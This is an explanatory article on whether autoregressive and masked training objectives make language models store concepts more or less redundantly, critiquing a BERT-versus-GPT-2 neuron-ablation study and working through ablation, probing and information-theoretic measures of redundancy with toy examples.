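# How training objectives shape the redundancy of concept representations in language models

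## What are the two training objectives, and what is a redundant concept?

A language model is a neural network that computes probabilities for the words of a text. Most language models are trained with one of two objectives. Under the autoregressive objective, used for GPT-2, Llama and Qwen, the network learns to predict each word from the words before it. Under the masked objective, used for Google's BERT, some words are hidden and the network learns to recover them from the words on both sides. With either objective, the trained network carries information about categories that no one labelled for it, such as whether a sentence is about sport or whether a verb is in the past tense. Researchers call these categories concepts. A concept is redundant, roughly speaking, when the network stores it in several places, so that switching some of them off does little damage.

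The two objectives might produce different amounts of redundancy. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) suggests in one sentence that autoregressive training may give GPT-2 "more sequential and less redundant" concepts. Most of the terms in that suggestion need to be defined before anyone can test it.

### From text to hidden states

Before a model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 entries. In the examples below, each word counts as one token.

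The model turns each token into a list of numbers that reflects both the token and its position in the text. It then updates this list in stages, and the list at any stage is called the hidden state of that position. In the base version of BERT, each hidden state has 768 numbers, so a six-token sentence has six hidden states, or 4,608 numbers, at every stage.

All the models discussed here are Transformers, which update their hidden states in a series of layers. Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block. The attention block moves information between positions using several heads that work in parallel. For each position, a head assigns a weight to every position it can attend to and takes a weighted average of the information at those positions. The feed-forward block then processes each position separately.

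A layer does not replace the hidden state. It adds to it. Leaving out the normalisation steps of real models, the update that Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models*, use for their Transformer comes to

$$h^{(l)} = h^{(l-1)} + a^{(l)} + f^{(l)},$$

where $h^{(l)}$ is the hidden state after layer $l$, $a^{(l)}$ is the contribution of attention and $f^{(l)}$ that of the feed-forward block. The running sum at each position is known as the residual stream. Whatever one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. At the end, a readout turns the final hidden state into an answer. During training this is a softmax over the vocabulary, which gives every token a probability; researchers who want the model to sort news articles, say, can attach a small classifier instead.

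### The two losses, worked on one sentence

Training consists of adjusting the network's weights to lower a number called the loss. Both objectives build their loss from the same ingredient, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.61. What differs is which tokens count, and what context the model has when it predicts them. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, set the two losses side by side. For a text of $T$ tokens, the autoregressive loss is

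$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AR}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}),$$

and the masked loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{masked}} = -\sum_{i \in M} \log p(x_i \mid \tilde{x}).$$

Here $M$ is the randomly chosen set of hidden positions, and $\tilde{x}$ is the text with a placeholder at each of them.

The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2025) works out the masked loss for the sentence *The early bird catches the worm*, with *early* and *worm* hidden. The table adds the autoregressive loss for the same sentence.

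| Token | Context under the autoregressive objective | Context under the masked objective |
|---|---|---|
| The | a start marker only | no prediction |
| early | The | The (blank) bird catches the (blank) |
| bird | The early | no prediction |
| catches | The early bird | no prediction |
| the | The early bird catches | no prediction |
| worm | The early bird catches the | The (blank) bird catches the (blank) |

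The autoregressive objective produces six predictions from the sentence, and the masked objective produces two. The masked objective provides far more context for predicting *early*, since it includes *bird* and *catches* to the right. The autoregressive objective provides more context for *worm* because it includes *early*, which the masked objective hides. The masked model also predicts its two blanks independently, so its prediction for one cannot help with the other. The designer chooses what share of tokens to hide. A common share is 15%, and Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tried 20% to 50% and found no single best value.

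The masked diffusion objective is a variant of the masked one in which the hidden share is no longer fixed. LLaDA, the 8-billion-parameter model that Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained in this way on 2.3 trillion tokens. For each training text the procedure draws a share $t$ at random between 0 and 1, hides each token with probability $t$, and computes

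$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{diffusion}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i \in M} \log p(x_i \mid \tilde{x})\right].$$

The factor $1/t$ compensates for the difference in the number of blanks. With $t = 1/3$, the six-word sentence has two blanks on average, and each counts three times. With $t = 1$, all six words are blank, and each counts once.

Because training covers everything from a few blanks to all blanks, the model can generate text. It starts with an answer that is all blanks, predicts every token at once, blanks out some of its predictions, and repeats with fewer blanks each time. Masked diffusion training is closer to autoregressive training than it looks. *Any-Order GPT as Masked Diffusion Model* (Xue, Xie and colleagues, 2025) sets out the proof that the masked diffusion loss equals the average autoregressive loss over all possible orders of prediction. Six tokens can be predicted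 in 720 orders, of which GPT-2 learned only left to right.

### The objective is not the attention mask

The objective determines what the model has to predict. A separate setting, the attention mask, determines which parts of the text each position can read. A causal mask lets a position read itself and the positions to its left, while a bidirectional mask lets it read the whole text. In practice, the two settings nearly always change together. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, for example, pair the autoregressive loss with a causal mask and the masked loss with a bidirectional one.

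Next-token prediction needs a causal mask because a model that could attend to the whole text would have the answer in its input and learn nothing useful. Prefix language models allow bidirectional attention over the opening of a document, but compute the loss only on the rest. A masked objective, however, can be used with a causal mask. Artetxe, Du and colleagues (2022) built such a model in *On the Role of Bidirectionality in Language Model Pre-Training*. They hid 15% of the tokens and moved the placeholders to the end of the document, keeping a record of each one's original position. A placeholder at the end can attend to all the visible tokens on both sides of its original position, even though the visible tokens can attend only to tokens on their left.

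They also trained a counterpart with bidirectional attention on the same data. At 125 million parameters, the causal version correctly filled in a single missing word 69.6% of the time and the bidirectional version 71.0%. At 355 million, the figures were 73.4% and 75.1%. So the attention mask makes some difference even when the masked objective is held constant, at least on this task.

More recent work also treats the training objective and the attention mask as separate choices. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) reports training Gemma-3, a small autoregressive model from Google, on a masked objective after removing its causal mask; all of the weights carry over when the mask is restored. Xue and colleagues similarly trained a masked diffusion model in a causal network the size of the smallest GPT-2. They did this because the usual comparison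 changes the objective and the architecture at once, so it can't show which one caused a difference. Comparisons between GPT-2 and BERT have the same problem.

### Neurons, concepts, probes and ablation

"Neuron" has more than one meaning in this literature. Haider and colleagues use it for one coordinate of a layer's hidden state, so BERT-base has 768 neurons per layer. The word has that meaning here unless a study uses it differently. The survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) uses it for one output dimension of any component, so a single attention head in BERT-base has 64 neurons. Other researchers use it only for units inside the feed-forward block. Counts of "concept neurons" from different studies may therefore not be comparable.

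A concept is a labelled category of inputs or words. Haider and colleagues mostly use categories of whole texts, such as the four topics in a news collection (world, sports, business, and science and technology). Sajjad and colleagues give word-level examples, such as words ending in "-ed" or names of cities. In both cases a person chooses the categories beforehand, and the model may not group language the same way.

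A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a concept from a model's hidden states. If it succeeds, the hidden states contain information about the concept. Researchers can also use a linear probe's weights to rank neurons, but the ranking depends partly on the probe's design. Sajjad and colleagues explain that a common penalty on the weights, L1, tends to make the probe rely on a few neurons, while another, L2, tends to spread the weight over groups of them. The same concept can therefore look concentrated or spread out, depending on the penalty.

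A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information either. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, someone could work out from the ripples which word the letters spelled, even though the pond does not use that information.

Ablation directly tests whether a model uses a component. The researcher overwrites the value of a neuron, head or layer, for instance with zero or an average, and measures what the model loses. Haider and colleagues call this neuron masking, which is unrelated to masked training or attention masks. Testing 768 neurons one at a time takes 768 experiments, and testing every pair takes 294,528. Testing every possible group is infeasible, so researchers rank the neurons first and remove them in bulk, or use some other approximation.

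### Local, distributed and redundant encoding

Suppose a hidden state has only four neurons and the concept is "this text is about sport". The encoding is local if neuron 1 has a high value for sports texts and the other three are unrelated to the topic. Removing neuron 1 then destroys the concept, while removing any of the others leaves it intact.

An encoding is distributed if the information is spread over several neurons, whether or not the model can spare any of them. If a text is about sport exactly when one of neurons 1 and 2 is high and the other is low, neither neuron is informative alone, so the model needs both. If instead all four neurons are high for sports texts and any one of them is enough for the readout, the encoding is still distributed, but it is also redundant because the model can lose any three of them and still identify sports texts.

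In many intermediate cases, every neuron carries a faint, noisy signal and the readout adds the signals up. Removing one neuron then lowers the model's confidence (the probability it assigns to the correct answer) but doesn't necessarily change which answer ranks first. Quantifying redundancy in these cases requires formal measures. A study can show that a concept involves hundreds of neurons without showing how redundant the concept is.

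Redundancy also differs from polysemanticity, the tendency of one neuron to respond to several concepts. Haider and colleagues found that the top 30% of GPT-2's neurons for positive film reviews overlapped by more than 60% with the top 30% for negative ones. This overlap measures how much the two concepts share neurons, not how many copies of each concept the model has.

### Three meanings of "sequential"

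A sequential encoding is one the model builds in steps, each depending on the one before. These steps could be layers, token positions or neurons, and the suggestion about GPT-2 has a different meaning in each case.

If the steps are layers, every Transformer, including BERT, is sequential to some degree, because each layer works on the previous layer's output. Any difference between the objectives would then have to be in how many layers a concept needs or how strictly later layers depend on earlier ones. Haider and colleagues report that in GPT-2, the activations for different concepts overlap heavily in the early layers, begin to separate around layers 5 and 6, and continue to separate after that. This is consistent with layers building a concept step by step, but also with several layers independently adding the same evidence to the residual stream, which would be redundancy.

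If the steps are token positions, the attention mask matters most. Under a causal mask, only the hidden state at *worm* can use all of *The early bird catches the worm*, because each earlier position can use only the tokens up to and including its own. Under a bidirectional mask, all six positions can use the full sentence from the first layer on.

Steps across neurons are harder to interpret because a layer computes all the coordinates of a hidden state together, so they have no order among themselves. One neuron can come before another only by feeding into it from an earlier layer or position. The order in this reading therefore still comes from layers or positions, but the reading adds the claim that the chain must pass through particular neurons.

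"Sequential" is not the opposite of "redundant" on any of these readings. Suppose a model builds a concept in three steps, with one neuron for each step, and an ablation removes each neuron independently with probability 1/2. The concept survives one time in eight. If each step instead has three interchangeable neurons, a step fails only when all three are removed, and the concept survives about 67% of the time. That makes it more robust than a concept built in a single step by a single neuron, which survives half the time. Adding steps creates more places where a break can occur, but whether an ablation causes one still depends on how many copies there are at each step.

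## Does comparing BERT with GPT-2 isolate the training objective?

Comparing BERT with GPT-2 does not isolate the training objective. The two models also differ in attention mask, pretraining data, normalisation, fine-tuning and the way they produce an answer. Haider and colleagues based their suggestion about GPT-2 on an ablation experiment with models that sort texts into classes. They zeroed the half of a layer's neurons that were most active for a class, and GPT-2 lost more accuracy than BERT. Any of the factors above could explain this. The result also depends on the measure. GPT-2 did worse than BERT on accuracy in every class of every dataset, but the gap in confidence was often small, and GPT-2 sometimes did better.

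### Accuracy and confidence give different answers

The table covers the three main datasets of the five on which Haider and colleagues tested both models. Each model's performance after ablation is its starting value minus the drop that they report. DBPedia-14 contains encyclopaedia entries in 14 categories, Emotions contains short messages in six, and AG-News contains news articles in four. The last column shows the probability each class would get if a model spread its probability evenly across the classes.

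| Dataset | BERT accuracy | GPT-2 accuracy | BERT confidence | GPT-2 confidence | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia-14 | 0.964 | 0.183 | 0.205 | 0.145 | 0.071 |
| Emotions | 0.603 | 0.170 | 0.201 | 0.154 | 0.167 |
| AG-News | 0.677 | 0.074 | 0.339 | 0.056 | 0.250 |

On DBPedia-14, the accuracies differ by 0.781 but the confidences differ by only 0.060. This can happen because BERT's confidence in the correct class can drop by more than half without causing any more errors. For example, if BERT gives the correct class a probability of 0.205 and the other 13 classes share the remaining 0.795 evenly, each of them gets 0.061, less than a third of the correct class's probability.

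GPT-2's average of 0.145 would also be enough to make the correct class the most probable if the other classes shared the rest evenly, at 0.066 each. But GPT-2 classified only 18% of the texts correctly, so on most texts some wrong class must have had a higher probability than the correct one. The ablation seems to have spread BERT's probability more evenly across the classes but shifted GPT-2's onto particular wrong ones. On class 10 of DBPedia-14, for example, GPT-2's confidence in the correct class after ablation was 0.308 and BERT's was 0.147, yet GPT-2 got 40% of the texts right and BERT got 97%.

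On Emotions, the confidence gap is even smaller, at 0.047, but it can still produce a large difference in accuracy. With six classes and the remaining probability split evenly among the wrong ones, the correct class ranks first only if its probability is above 0.167. BERT's average is just above this threshold and GPT-2's is just below it.

The two measures agree best on AG-News, where both show that the ablation clearly damaged GPT-2's answers more than BERT's. The confidence gap is 0.283. GPT-2's confidence in the correct class is 0.056, far below the 0.25 of an even split among four classes, so at that level at least one of the other classes must have a higher probability.

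The confidence result reverses on SST-2, a set of short extracts from film reviews. After ablation, GPT-2's confidence was 0.779 on one class and 0.755 on the other, while BERT's was 0.574 and 0.607. GPT-2 still lost more accuracy. Across the 28 classes in the five datasets, BERT's accuracy after ablation was higher than GPT-2's in every class, but its confidence was higher in only 21.

BERT's near-perfect accuracy on DBPedia-14 also hides considerable damage. A readout gives each class a score, and the softmax turns differences between scores into probabilities. If the wrong classes share their probability evenly, the lead of the correct class in score is

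$$m = \log \frac{p\,(K-1)}{1-p},$$

where $p$ is the confidence and $K$ is the number of classes. Treating the averages as one typical text, BERT's lead fell from about 7.3 to 1.2 on DBPedia-14, from 3.2 to 0.2 on Emotions and from 3.7 to 0.4 on AG-News. BERT lost more than four-fifths of its lead each time. It kept 96% accuracy on DBPedia-14 because it had started so far ahead.

These figures are trimmed means, which leave out some of the highest and lowest values before averaging over classes. On DBPedia-14, trimming exaggerates the difference between the models. With ordinary means over all 14 classes, BERT's accuracy is 0.944 and GPT-2's is 0.232. Their confidences are 0.205 and 0.179, which reduces the confidence gap from 0.060 to 0.026.

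If BERT still ranks the correct class first after ablation, its remaining neurons must carry enough information to do so. GPT-2's errors do not show that this information is gone, because a readout can give wrong answers even when the information is still there. On IMDB, a set of longer film reviews with two classes, Haider and colleagues ablated the neurons for one class. GPT-2 then classified 3% of that class and 99% of the other correctly, which means it gave nearly every review the same label. This could happen because the model lost all information about sentiment, or because ablation added a constant shift in favour of one label while the hidden state still separated the two kinds of review.

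### The models give their answers in different ways

For BERT, Haider and colleagues used top-performing models from the model-sharing site Hugging Face that other people had fine-tuned for classification. Each model has a small classifier with one output per class. The classifier uses the hidden state at [CLS], a special token at the start of every input, and the researchers ablated that state.

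They fine-tuned GPT-2 themselves, for three passes through each dataset. They added each class label to the vocabulary as a new token and trained the model to produce the correct label after the text and a separator. They did the ablation at the last position, where GPT-2 predicts the label.

The paper does not state whether GPT-2 had to rank the correct label above all 50,000 or so tokens in its vocabulary or only above the other labels. In the first case, an ablation could cause an error by raising the probability of an unrelated word, which cannot happen with BERT's classifier, and GPT-2 would look more fragile as a result. The IMDB result suggests that this was not the main problem, at least on that dataset, since GPT-2 still gave the correct label a probability of 0.979 on the untargeted class.

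Fine-tuning could bias the comparison in either direction. The BERT classifiers may have been trained for longer, or with more dropout, which switches off random neurons during training and so discourages reliance on any one of them. Either could make BERT more robust for reasons unrelated to its pretraining. The new label tokens may have made GPT-2 less robust, since their readout weights were trained for only three passes. If the BERT classifiers had less training than GPT-2, the bias would instead favor GPT-2.

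BERT's [CLS] and GPT-2's last position were also trained differently. Besides filling in blanks, BERT was originally trained to predict from [CLS] whether one passage followed another. So [CLS] was trained to summarise whole texts before any fine-tuning, while GPT-2's last position was trained only to predict the next token. This difference probably favours BERT, and it does not come from the masked objective.

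### The ablated layer is uncertain

In their main text, Haider and colleagues place the ablation at the "penultimate layer". In their appendix, they compare all 12 layers of GPT-2 on Emotions and recommend layer 12, the last one. "Penultimate" could mean layer 11, or layer 12 if the readout counts as the final layer.

Their class-by-class results suggest that they used layer 12 for GPT-2. In the main experiment, accuracy on class 4 of Emotions fell by 0.754. In the layer comparison, which removed only 20% of neurons, it fell by 0.655 at layer 12 and by 0.152 at layer 11. Accuracy on class 5 fell by 0.587 in the main experiment and by 0.718 at layer 12, but rose slightly at layer 11. They give no layer comparison for BERT, so it is unclear which layer they used for that model.

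The layer matters because the ablation affects only one position. Suppose the text is about sport and the researcher removes that information from [CLS] after layer 11. The hidden states of words such as *goal* and *striker* are still intact, and the attention block in layer 12 can copy the information from them back to [CLS]. If the researcher removes it after layer 12 instead, no attention follows, so the readout can use only what remains at [CLS].

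If Haider and colleagues ablated BERT at layer 11 and GPT-2 at layer 12, BERT's final layer could have recovered the ablated information, but GPT-2 had no later layer that could do so. Swapping the layers would have favoured GPT-2. If they ablated both models at layer 12, neither could recover the information this way, and the comparison avoids this confound.

It is also unclear what share of GPT-2's neurons was removed in the Emotions experiment. The paper reports the same class-by-class drops in accuracy twice, once for removing 30% of neurons and once, apparently, for removing 50%. If 30% is right, GPT-2's drops came from a smaller ablation than BERT's, which would strengthen the original interpretation.

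A larger discrepancy appears in the AG-News results for a gentler version of the ablation, which zeroes a neuron only when its value lies within the range typical of the target class. GPT-2's accuracy after this ablation is 0.096 in the main results, but about 0.61 in a separate test of how wide the range should be, at nearly the same width. The paper does not explain why the two figures differ. BERT's accuracy in the main results is 0.687, so most of the gap between the models disappears if the second GPT-2 figure is used.

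### Normalisation and a few very large neurons

Both models use layer normalisation (LayerNorm), which subtracts the mean of a hidden state's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. BERT normalises the residual stream after every block, whereas GPT-2 normalises only the copy that enters each block, so the residual stream can grow. GPT-2 then applies one final LayerNorm before the readout.

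This affects the result of zeroing a neuron. Suppose a hidden state has four neurons with values 10, 1, −1 and 0. Leaving out the learned scaling used in real models, LayerNorm turns these into about 1.71, −0.34, −0.80 and −0.57. If we zero the first neuron before normalising, LayerNorm instead gives about 0, 1.41, −1.41 and 0. The second neuron has changed sign and grown to about four times its magnitude, although we only zeroed the first. Without LayerNorm after the ablation, the second neuron would have stayed at 1.

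If Haider and colleagues zeroed GPT-2's neurons at the output of layer 12, the final LayerNorm came after the ablation and rescaled everything that remained. The readout then received a hidden state of normal size pointing in an unusual direction, which could produce confident wrong answers. BERT has no LayerNorm after layer 12, so an ablation there shrinks the hidden state. The scores then tend to move closer together, often without changing their order. These effects would produce the pattern in the table, with low confidence and high accuracy for BERT and low values of both for GPT-2. This explanation is a hypothesis, since it depends on the layer and the exact point of the ablation.

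The choice of neurons could make this worse. In both BERT and GPT-2, a few neurons have values many times larger than the rest. Haider and colleagues ranked neurons by their average absolute activation on the target class, so they would tend to remove these large neurons first, whether or not the neurons were related to the class. For example, neuron 675 of GPT-2 was in the top 5% for all four AG-News classes, but its values overlapped completely across classes, so it could not help tell them apart. Such neurons can grow larger in GPT-2 than in BERT because GPT-2's residual stream is unnormalised, so this ranking probably makes GPT-2 look more fragile.

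In their own comparison, the choice of ranking method made a large difference. Removing 30% of GPT-2's neurons on Emotions lowered accuracy by 0.735 when they ranked neurons by activation, but by only 0.052 when they ranked them by the weights of a linear probe. The second figure is a trimmed mean that leaves out a drop of 0.613 in one class. With that class included, the mean drop is still only 0.124. GPT-2 can therefore lose nearly a third of its neurons, including those that a probe relies on most, and still identify most of the emotions. They did not repeat this comparison for BERT.

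Haider and colleagues also did not ablate a random set of neurons of the same size. Without that baseline, it is hard to tell how much of GPT-2's drop comes from losing the concept rather than from losing a large part of the hidden state. If ablating random neurons caused a similar drop in GPT-2 but not in BERT, GPT-2 would be more sensitive to any large ablation. If it did little damage to either model, there would be a stronger case that the models store concepts differently.

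### Pretraining data, tokenizers and the number of models

BERT learned from books and English Wikipedia, while GPT-2 learned from web pages linked on Reddit, excluding Wikipedia. This difference matters most for DBPedia-14, whose entries come from Wikipedia. BERT may have learned those categories more thoroughly before fine-tuning, which would favour it on the dataset where the accuracy gap is largest. Both models started at about 99% accuracy there, but they may not have been equally far from making a mistake.

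The tokenizers also differ. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens, fewer than GPT-2's, so the two models can split the same text into different numbers of tokens. There is no obvious reason for this to favour either model when the ablation affects a single position. But one model may split rare names into more pieces than the other, which could make some categories harder to recognise.

A more serious limitation is that the comparison includes only one model for each objective, a pretrained masked model and a fine-tuned autoregressive one. Haider and colleagues mention DistilBERT, a smaller model derived from BERT, in their training details, but report no results for it. The accuracy result holds for several kinds of text across their five datasets, but every dataset involves the same two sets of pretrained weights, so the result may not extend to other masked and autoregressive models.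 Retraining either model from a different random starting point might increase or reduce the gap.

### Llama's larger drop does not settle the matter

Llama-3.2-3B is also autoregressive. Haider and colleagues found that it lost even more accuracy than GPT-2, although they removed only 30% of its neurons. On DBPedia-14, its accuracy fell from 1.000 to 0.008. However, they tested Llama quite differently, so this result may not be a second case in favour of their explanation.

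Llama was not fine-tuned for these tasks. Instead, Haider and colleagues prompted it with a few labelled examples, had it complete the next label, and kept only texts it classified correctly, up to 2,000 per class. Its starting accuracy is therefore 1.000 on AG-News and DBPedia-14, although its 0.815 on Emotions does not fit this description. With this selection, accuracy can only fall. The selected texts also include some that Llama classified correctly by a narrow margin, and a small disturbance is enough to change those answers. Its starting confidence on DBPedia-14 was only 0.533, compared with 0.990 for GPT-2.

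Ablating the neurons for one DBPedia-14 class in Llama also lowered accuracy on the other classes by 0.912 on average, almost as much as on the target class. In GPT-2, the average drop on the other classes was 0.154. Llama seems to have lost much of its ability to do the classification task from examples, so we can learn little from this result about how redundantly it represents a single class.

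Haider and colleagues suggest that Llama was more vulnerable because it had no task-specific fine-tuning. They may well be right, but if fine-tuning can change robustness this much, the different fine-tuning of BERT and GPT-2 could have affected theirs too.

### The best case for the original interpretation

Despite these problems, the result is hard to dismiss. BERT and GPT-2 had almost the same accuracy before ablation, within about 0.01 on all three of the main datasets. Their usual base versions also have the same number of layers and of neurons per layer. After ablation, BERT was more accurate than GPT-2 in all 28 classes, from film reviews to encyclopaedia entries. If the confounds acted in random directions, we would expect at least a few exceptions.

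The damage to GPT-2 was also fairly specific to the target class. On the main datasets, ablating the neurons for one class reduced accuracy by 0.74 to 0.87 on that class and by 0.10 to 0.16 on the others. So GPT-2 did not stop working altogether when it lost a large part of its hidden state. BERT's accuracy on the other classes did not fall, as we would expect if its remaining neurons carried enough information about every class.

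The most useful support comes from a measurement that involves no ablation. For pairs of classes, Haider and colleagues calculated how much each neuron's values for one class overlapped with its values for the other. On AG-News, the overlap was below 25% in 52% of cases for BERT and 23% for GPT-2. The figures were 56% and 22% on Emotions, and 86% and 67% on DBPedia-14. More of BERT's neurons can therefore distinguish between classes on their own. If many neurons can each do this, losing some of them should do less harm, which is roughly what redundant encoding means.

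This evidence avoids the problems with zeroing, LayerNorm and the choice among output tokens, but the models still differ in fine-tuning, pretraining data and token position. A well-trained classifier might develop many such neurons at [CLS] whatever its original objective. Haider and colleagues are also less definite about GPT-2 in their appendix, where they group it with BERT and DistilBERT as models that can lose up to half of their neurons with little effect, and take this as a sign of "substantial neuronal redundancy". Their data support the narrower claim that this fine-tuned BERT kept its answers better than this fine-tuned GPT-2 under one kind of ablation.

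## How can an ablation reveal redundancy, and when does it mislead?

An ablation reveals redundancy when removing several neurons together does more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each one alone. Removing a single neuron shows little. The model's answer may stay the same because other neurons hold copies of the concept, or because the neuron supplied only a small part of the evidence and the model had more than it needed. An ablation can also damage the model for reasons unrelated to the concept, or do no damage because it removed a copy the model wasn't using.

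### Four neurons, two kinds of storage

Suppose half of the texts in a collection are about sport, and a hidden state has four neurons. A readout turns them into a score $s$, and the model answers "sport" if $s$ is above a threshold $\theta$. The probability it gives to "sport" is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s-\theta)}},$$

with $\theta = 1.5$.

In case A, each of the four neurons carries a full copy of the concept. Its value is 4 for a sports text and 0 otherwise, and the readout takes the largest of the four values. In case B, each neuron carries a quarter of the evidence. Its value is 1 for a sports text and 0 otherwise, and the readout adds the four values. In both cases a sports text scores 4 and any other text scores 0, so the two models give the same answers with the same confidence. The table shows what happens to a sports text as we set more neurons to zero.

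| Neurons removed | Score, case A | Confidence, case A | Score, case B | Confidence, case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.92 | 4 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.92 | 3 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.92 | 2 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.92 | 1 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.18 |

Removing one neuron leaves the answer correct in both cases. A researcher who removed the neurons one at a time and recorded only accuracy would conclude that none of them matters. The two cases already differ in confidence after one removal, but they differ in accuracy only after three, when case B gives the wrong answer and case A still gives the right one.

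How many neurons case B can lose depends on the threshold. With $\theta = 0.5$ it can lose three, like case A. With $\theta = 2.5$ it can lose one, and with $\theta = 3.5$ it can't lose any. Changing the threshold changes the amount of spare evidence but not the neurons.

This matters for the comparison between BERT and GPT-2 because Haider and colleagues removed a fixed share of each model's neurons. With half of its neurons removed, case B is right at a threshold of 1.5 and wrong at 2.5. Two models could therefore store a concept in the same way and still differ sharply in accuracy after the same ablation. BERT's results look more like case B than case A, because the correct class's lead shrank sharply. If BERT stored full copies of the concept, that lead should have stayed about the same until the ablation removed the last copy.

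### Measures based on removing neurons

An ablation curve shows the model's performance $P(q)$ after removing a share $q$ of its neurons. The area under it,

$$\text{area} = \int_0^1 P(q)\,dq,$$

summarises the curve in one number. Joining the confidences in the table with straight lines gives an area of 0.83 for case A and 0.59 for case B. For accuracy, the areas are 0.88 and 0.63. With $\theta = 0.5$, however, the two accuracy curves would be identical, so the area under an accuracy curve also depends on spare evidence. It depends on the order of removal too. A random order measures the typical damage from losing neurons, while an order that starts with the most important ones comes closer to the worst case.

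The interaction between single and joint ablations tests for redundancy more directly. If $D(S)$ is the drop in performance after removing a set of neurons $S$, the interaction is

$$I(S) = D(S) - \sum_{i \in S} D(\{i\}).$$

A positive interaction means the neurons were redundant, with each able to compensate for the loss of others. A value of zero means their contributions add up. A negative value means they depended on one another. If a concept needs two neurons and fails without either, removing both does no more damage than removing one. A chain of steps, each with a single neuron, would give a negative value for the same reason. The suggestion that GPT-2's concepts are "more sequential and less redundant" therefore predicts lower interactions in GPT-2 than in BERT.

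The interaction among all four neurons, measured on the score, is 4 in case A and 0 in case B. Testing pairs would not have been enough, because removing any two neurons in case A has no effect.

Measuring interactions on accuracy can make additive evidence look redundant. In case B, removing any one neuron doesn't reduce accuracy on sports texts, but removing three reduces it to zero, so the interaction is positive even though each neuron contributes its own quarter. Measuring interactions on the score avoids this problem. But if only a linear readout follows the ablated layer, the effects on the score always add up exactly, and the interaction is zero whatever the neurons contain. Ablating that layer can detect spare evidence but not interchangeable copies. To find copies, a researcher has to ablate an earlier layer, followed by nonlinear steps that could combine them.

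### Measures based on what neurons contain

Other measures leave the model's answers aside and ask how much the neurons' contents overlap. The simplest is the correlation between two neurons,

$$r_{ij} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(h_i, h_j)}{\sigma_i \sigma_j},$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of neuron $i$ over many texts. It is 1 for every pair in both case A and case B, since all four neurons rise and fall together. Correlation is still useful for choosing what to remove: Sajjad and colleagues describe work that clusters similar neurons first and then ablates each cluster as a group.

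A second measure is the size of the smallest subset of neurons from which a probe can still identify the concept:

$$k^* = \min\{|S| : \text{acc}(h_S) \ge (1-\varepsilon)\,\text{acc}(h)\}.$$

Here $h_S$ contains only the neurons in $S$, and $\varepsilon$ is the loss of accuracy the researcher accepts. A small $k^*$ means the remaining neurons add little accuracy. In the example, $k^*$ is 1 in both cases. One neuron in case B contributes only a quarter of the score, but a probe can set its own threshold, so that neuron alone still separates sports texts from all others.

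The result changes if each neuron's value also varies randomly from text to text, independently of the others, with a standard deviation of 1. A probe on one neuron is then right 98% of the time in case A but only 69% in case B, where a probe on all four reaches 84%. If we accept a 5% relative loss in accuracy, $k^*$ is 1 in case A and 3 in case B. The correlation between neurons also differs, at 0.8 in case A and 0.2 in case B. These measures can therefore detect copies when each neuron is noisy, but not when every neuron is reliable and the readout happens to need several.

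In practice, researchers estimate $k^*$ by testing the top $k$ neurons of a ranking, so the result depends on the probe as well as the model. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) combines L1 and L2 penalties so that the probe can pick out both single neurons and groups. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) found that one type of probe, using neurons in random order or even from worst to best, sometimes did better than another type using its own ranking.

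Partial information decomposition divides the information that two neurons carry about a concept $C$ into four parts: redundant ($R$), unique to each neuron ($U_1$ and $U_2$) and synergistic ($S$), which is available only from both together. If $I$ now stands for mutual information, these parts satisfy

$$I(C;N_1) = R + U_1, \qquad I(C;N_2) = R + U_2,$$

$$I(C;N_1,N_2) = R + U_1 + U_2 + S.$$

There are three equations for four unknowns, so a full decomposition needs a further definition of $R$, and theorists have proposed several. The difference between redundancy and synergy needs no further definition:

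$$R - S = I(C;N_1) + I(C;N_2) - I(C;N_1,N_2).$$

In the noise-free example, each neuron carries one bit about the topic and any pair also carries one bit, so $R - S$ is 1 in both cases. For two neurons that reveal the topic only in combination, $R - S$ is −1.

Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, ran a test of this kind on BERT. They split the 768 neurons of its fourth layer into two halves and estimated how much information each half carried about a word's depth in the sentence's parse tree. The first half carried 2.2 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), the second 2.6 and the whole layer 2.7. That makes $R - S$ about 2.1 nats, so nearly all the information about depth in the first half was also in the second. Each estimate is a lower bound obtained from a trained network, so the difference is approximate. The test also cannot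 show whether the layer held two copies of the information or many more, and they ran it only on versions of BERT, so it does not compare the training objectives.

### Counting rounds of null-space projection

Another possible measure is the number of steps needed to erase a concept. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative null-space projection for this kind of erasure. The researcher trains a linear probe for the concept, takes the direction $w$ that it uses, and removes that direction from every hidden state:

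$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\,w.$$

A second probe, trained on what is left, finds another direction, and the procedure repeats until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common class. With more than two classes, each round removes several directions. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds to remove gender from a set of word vectors. A linear classifier's accuracy at separating male-biased from female-biased words dropped from 100% to 49.3%.

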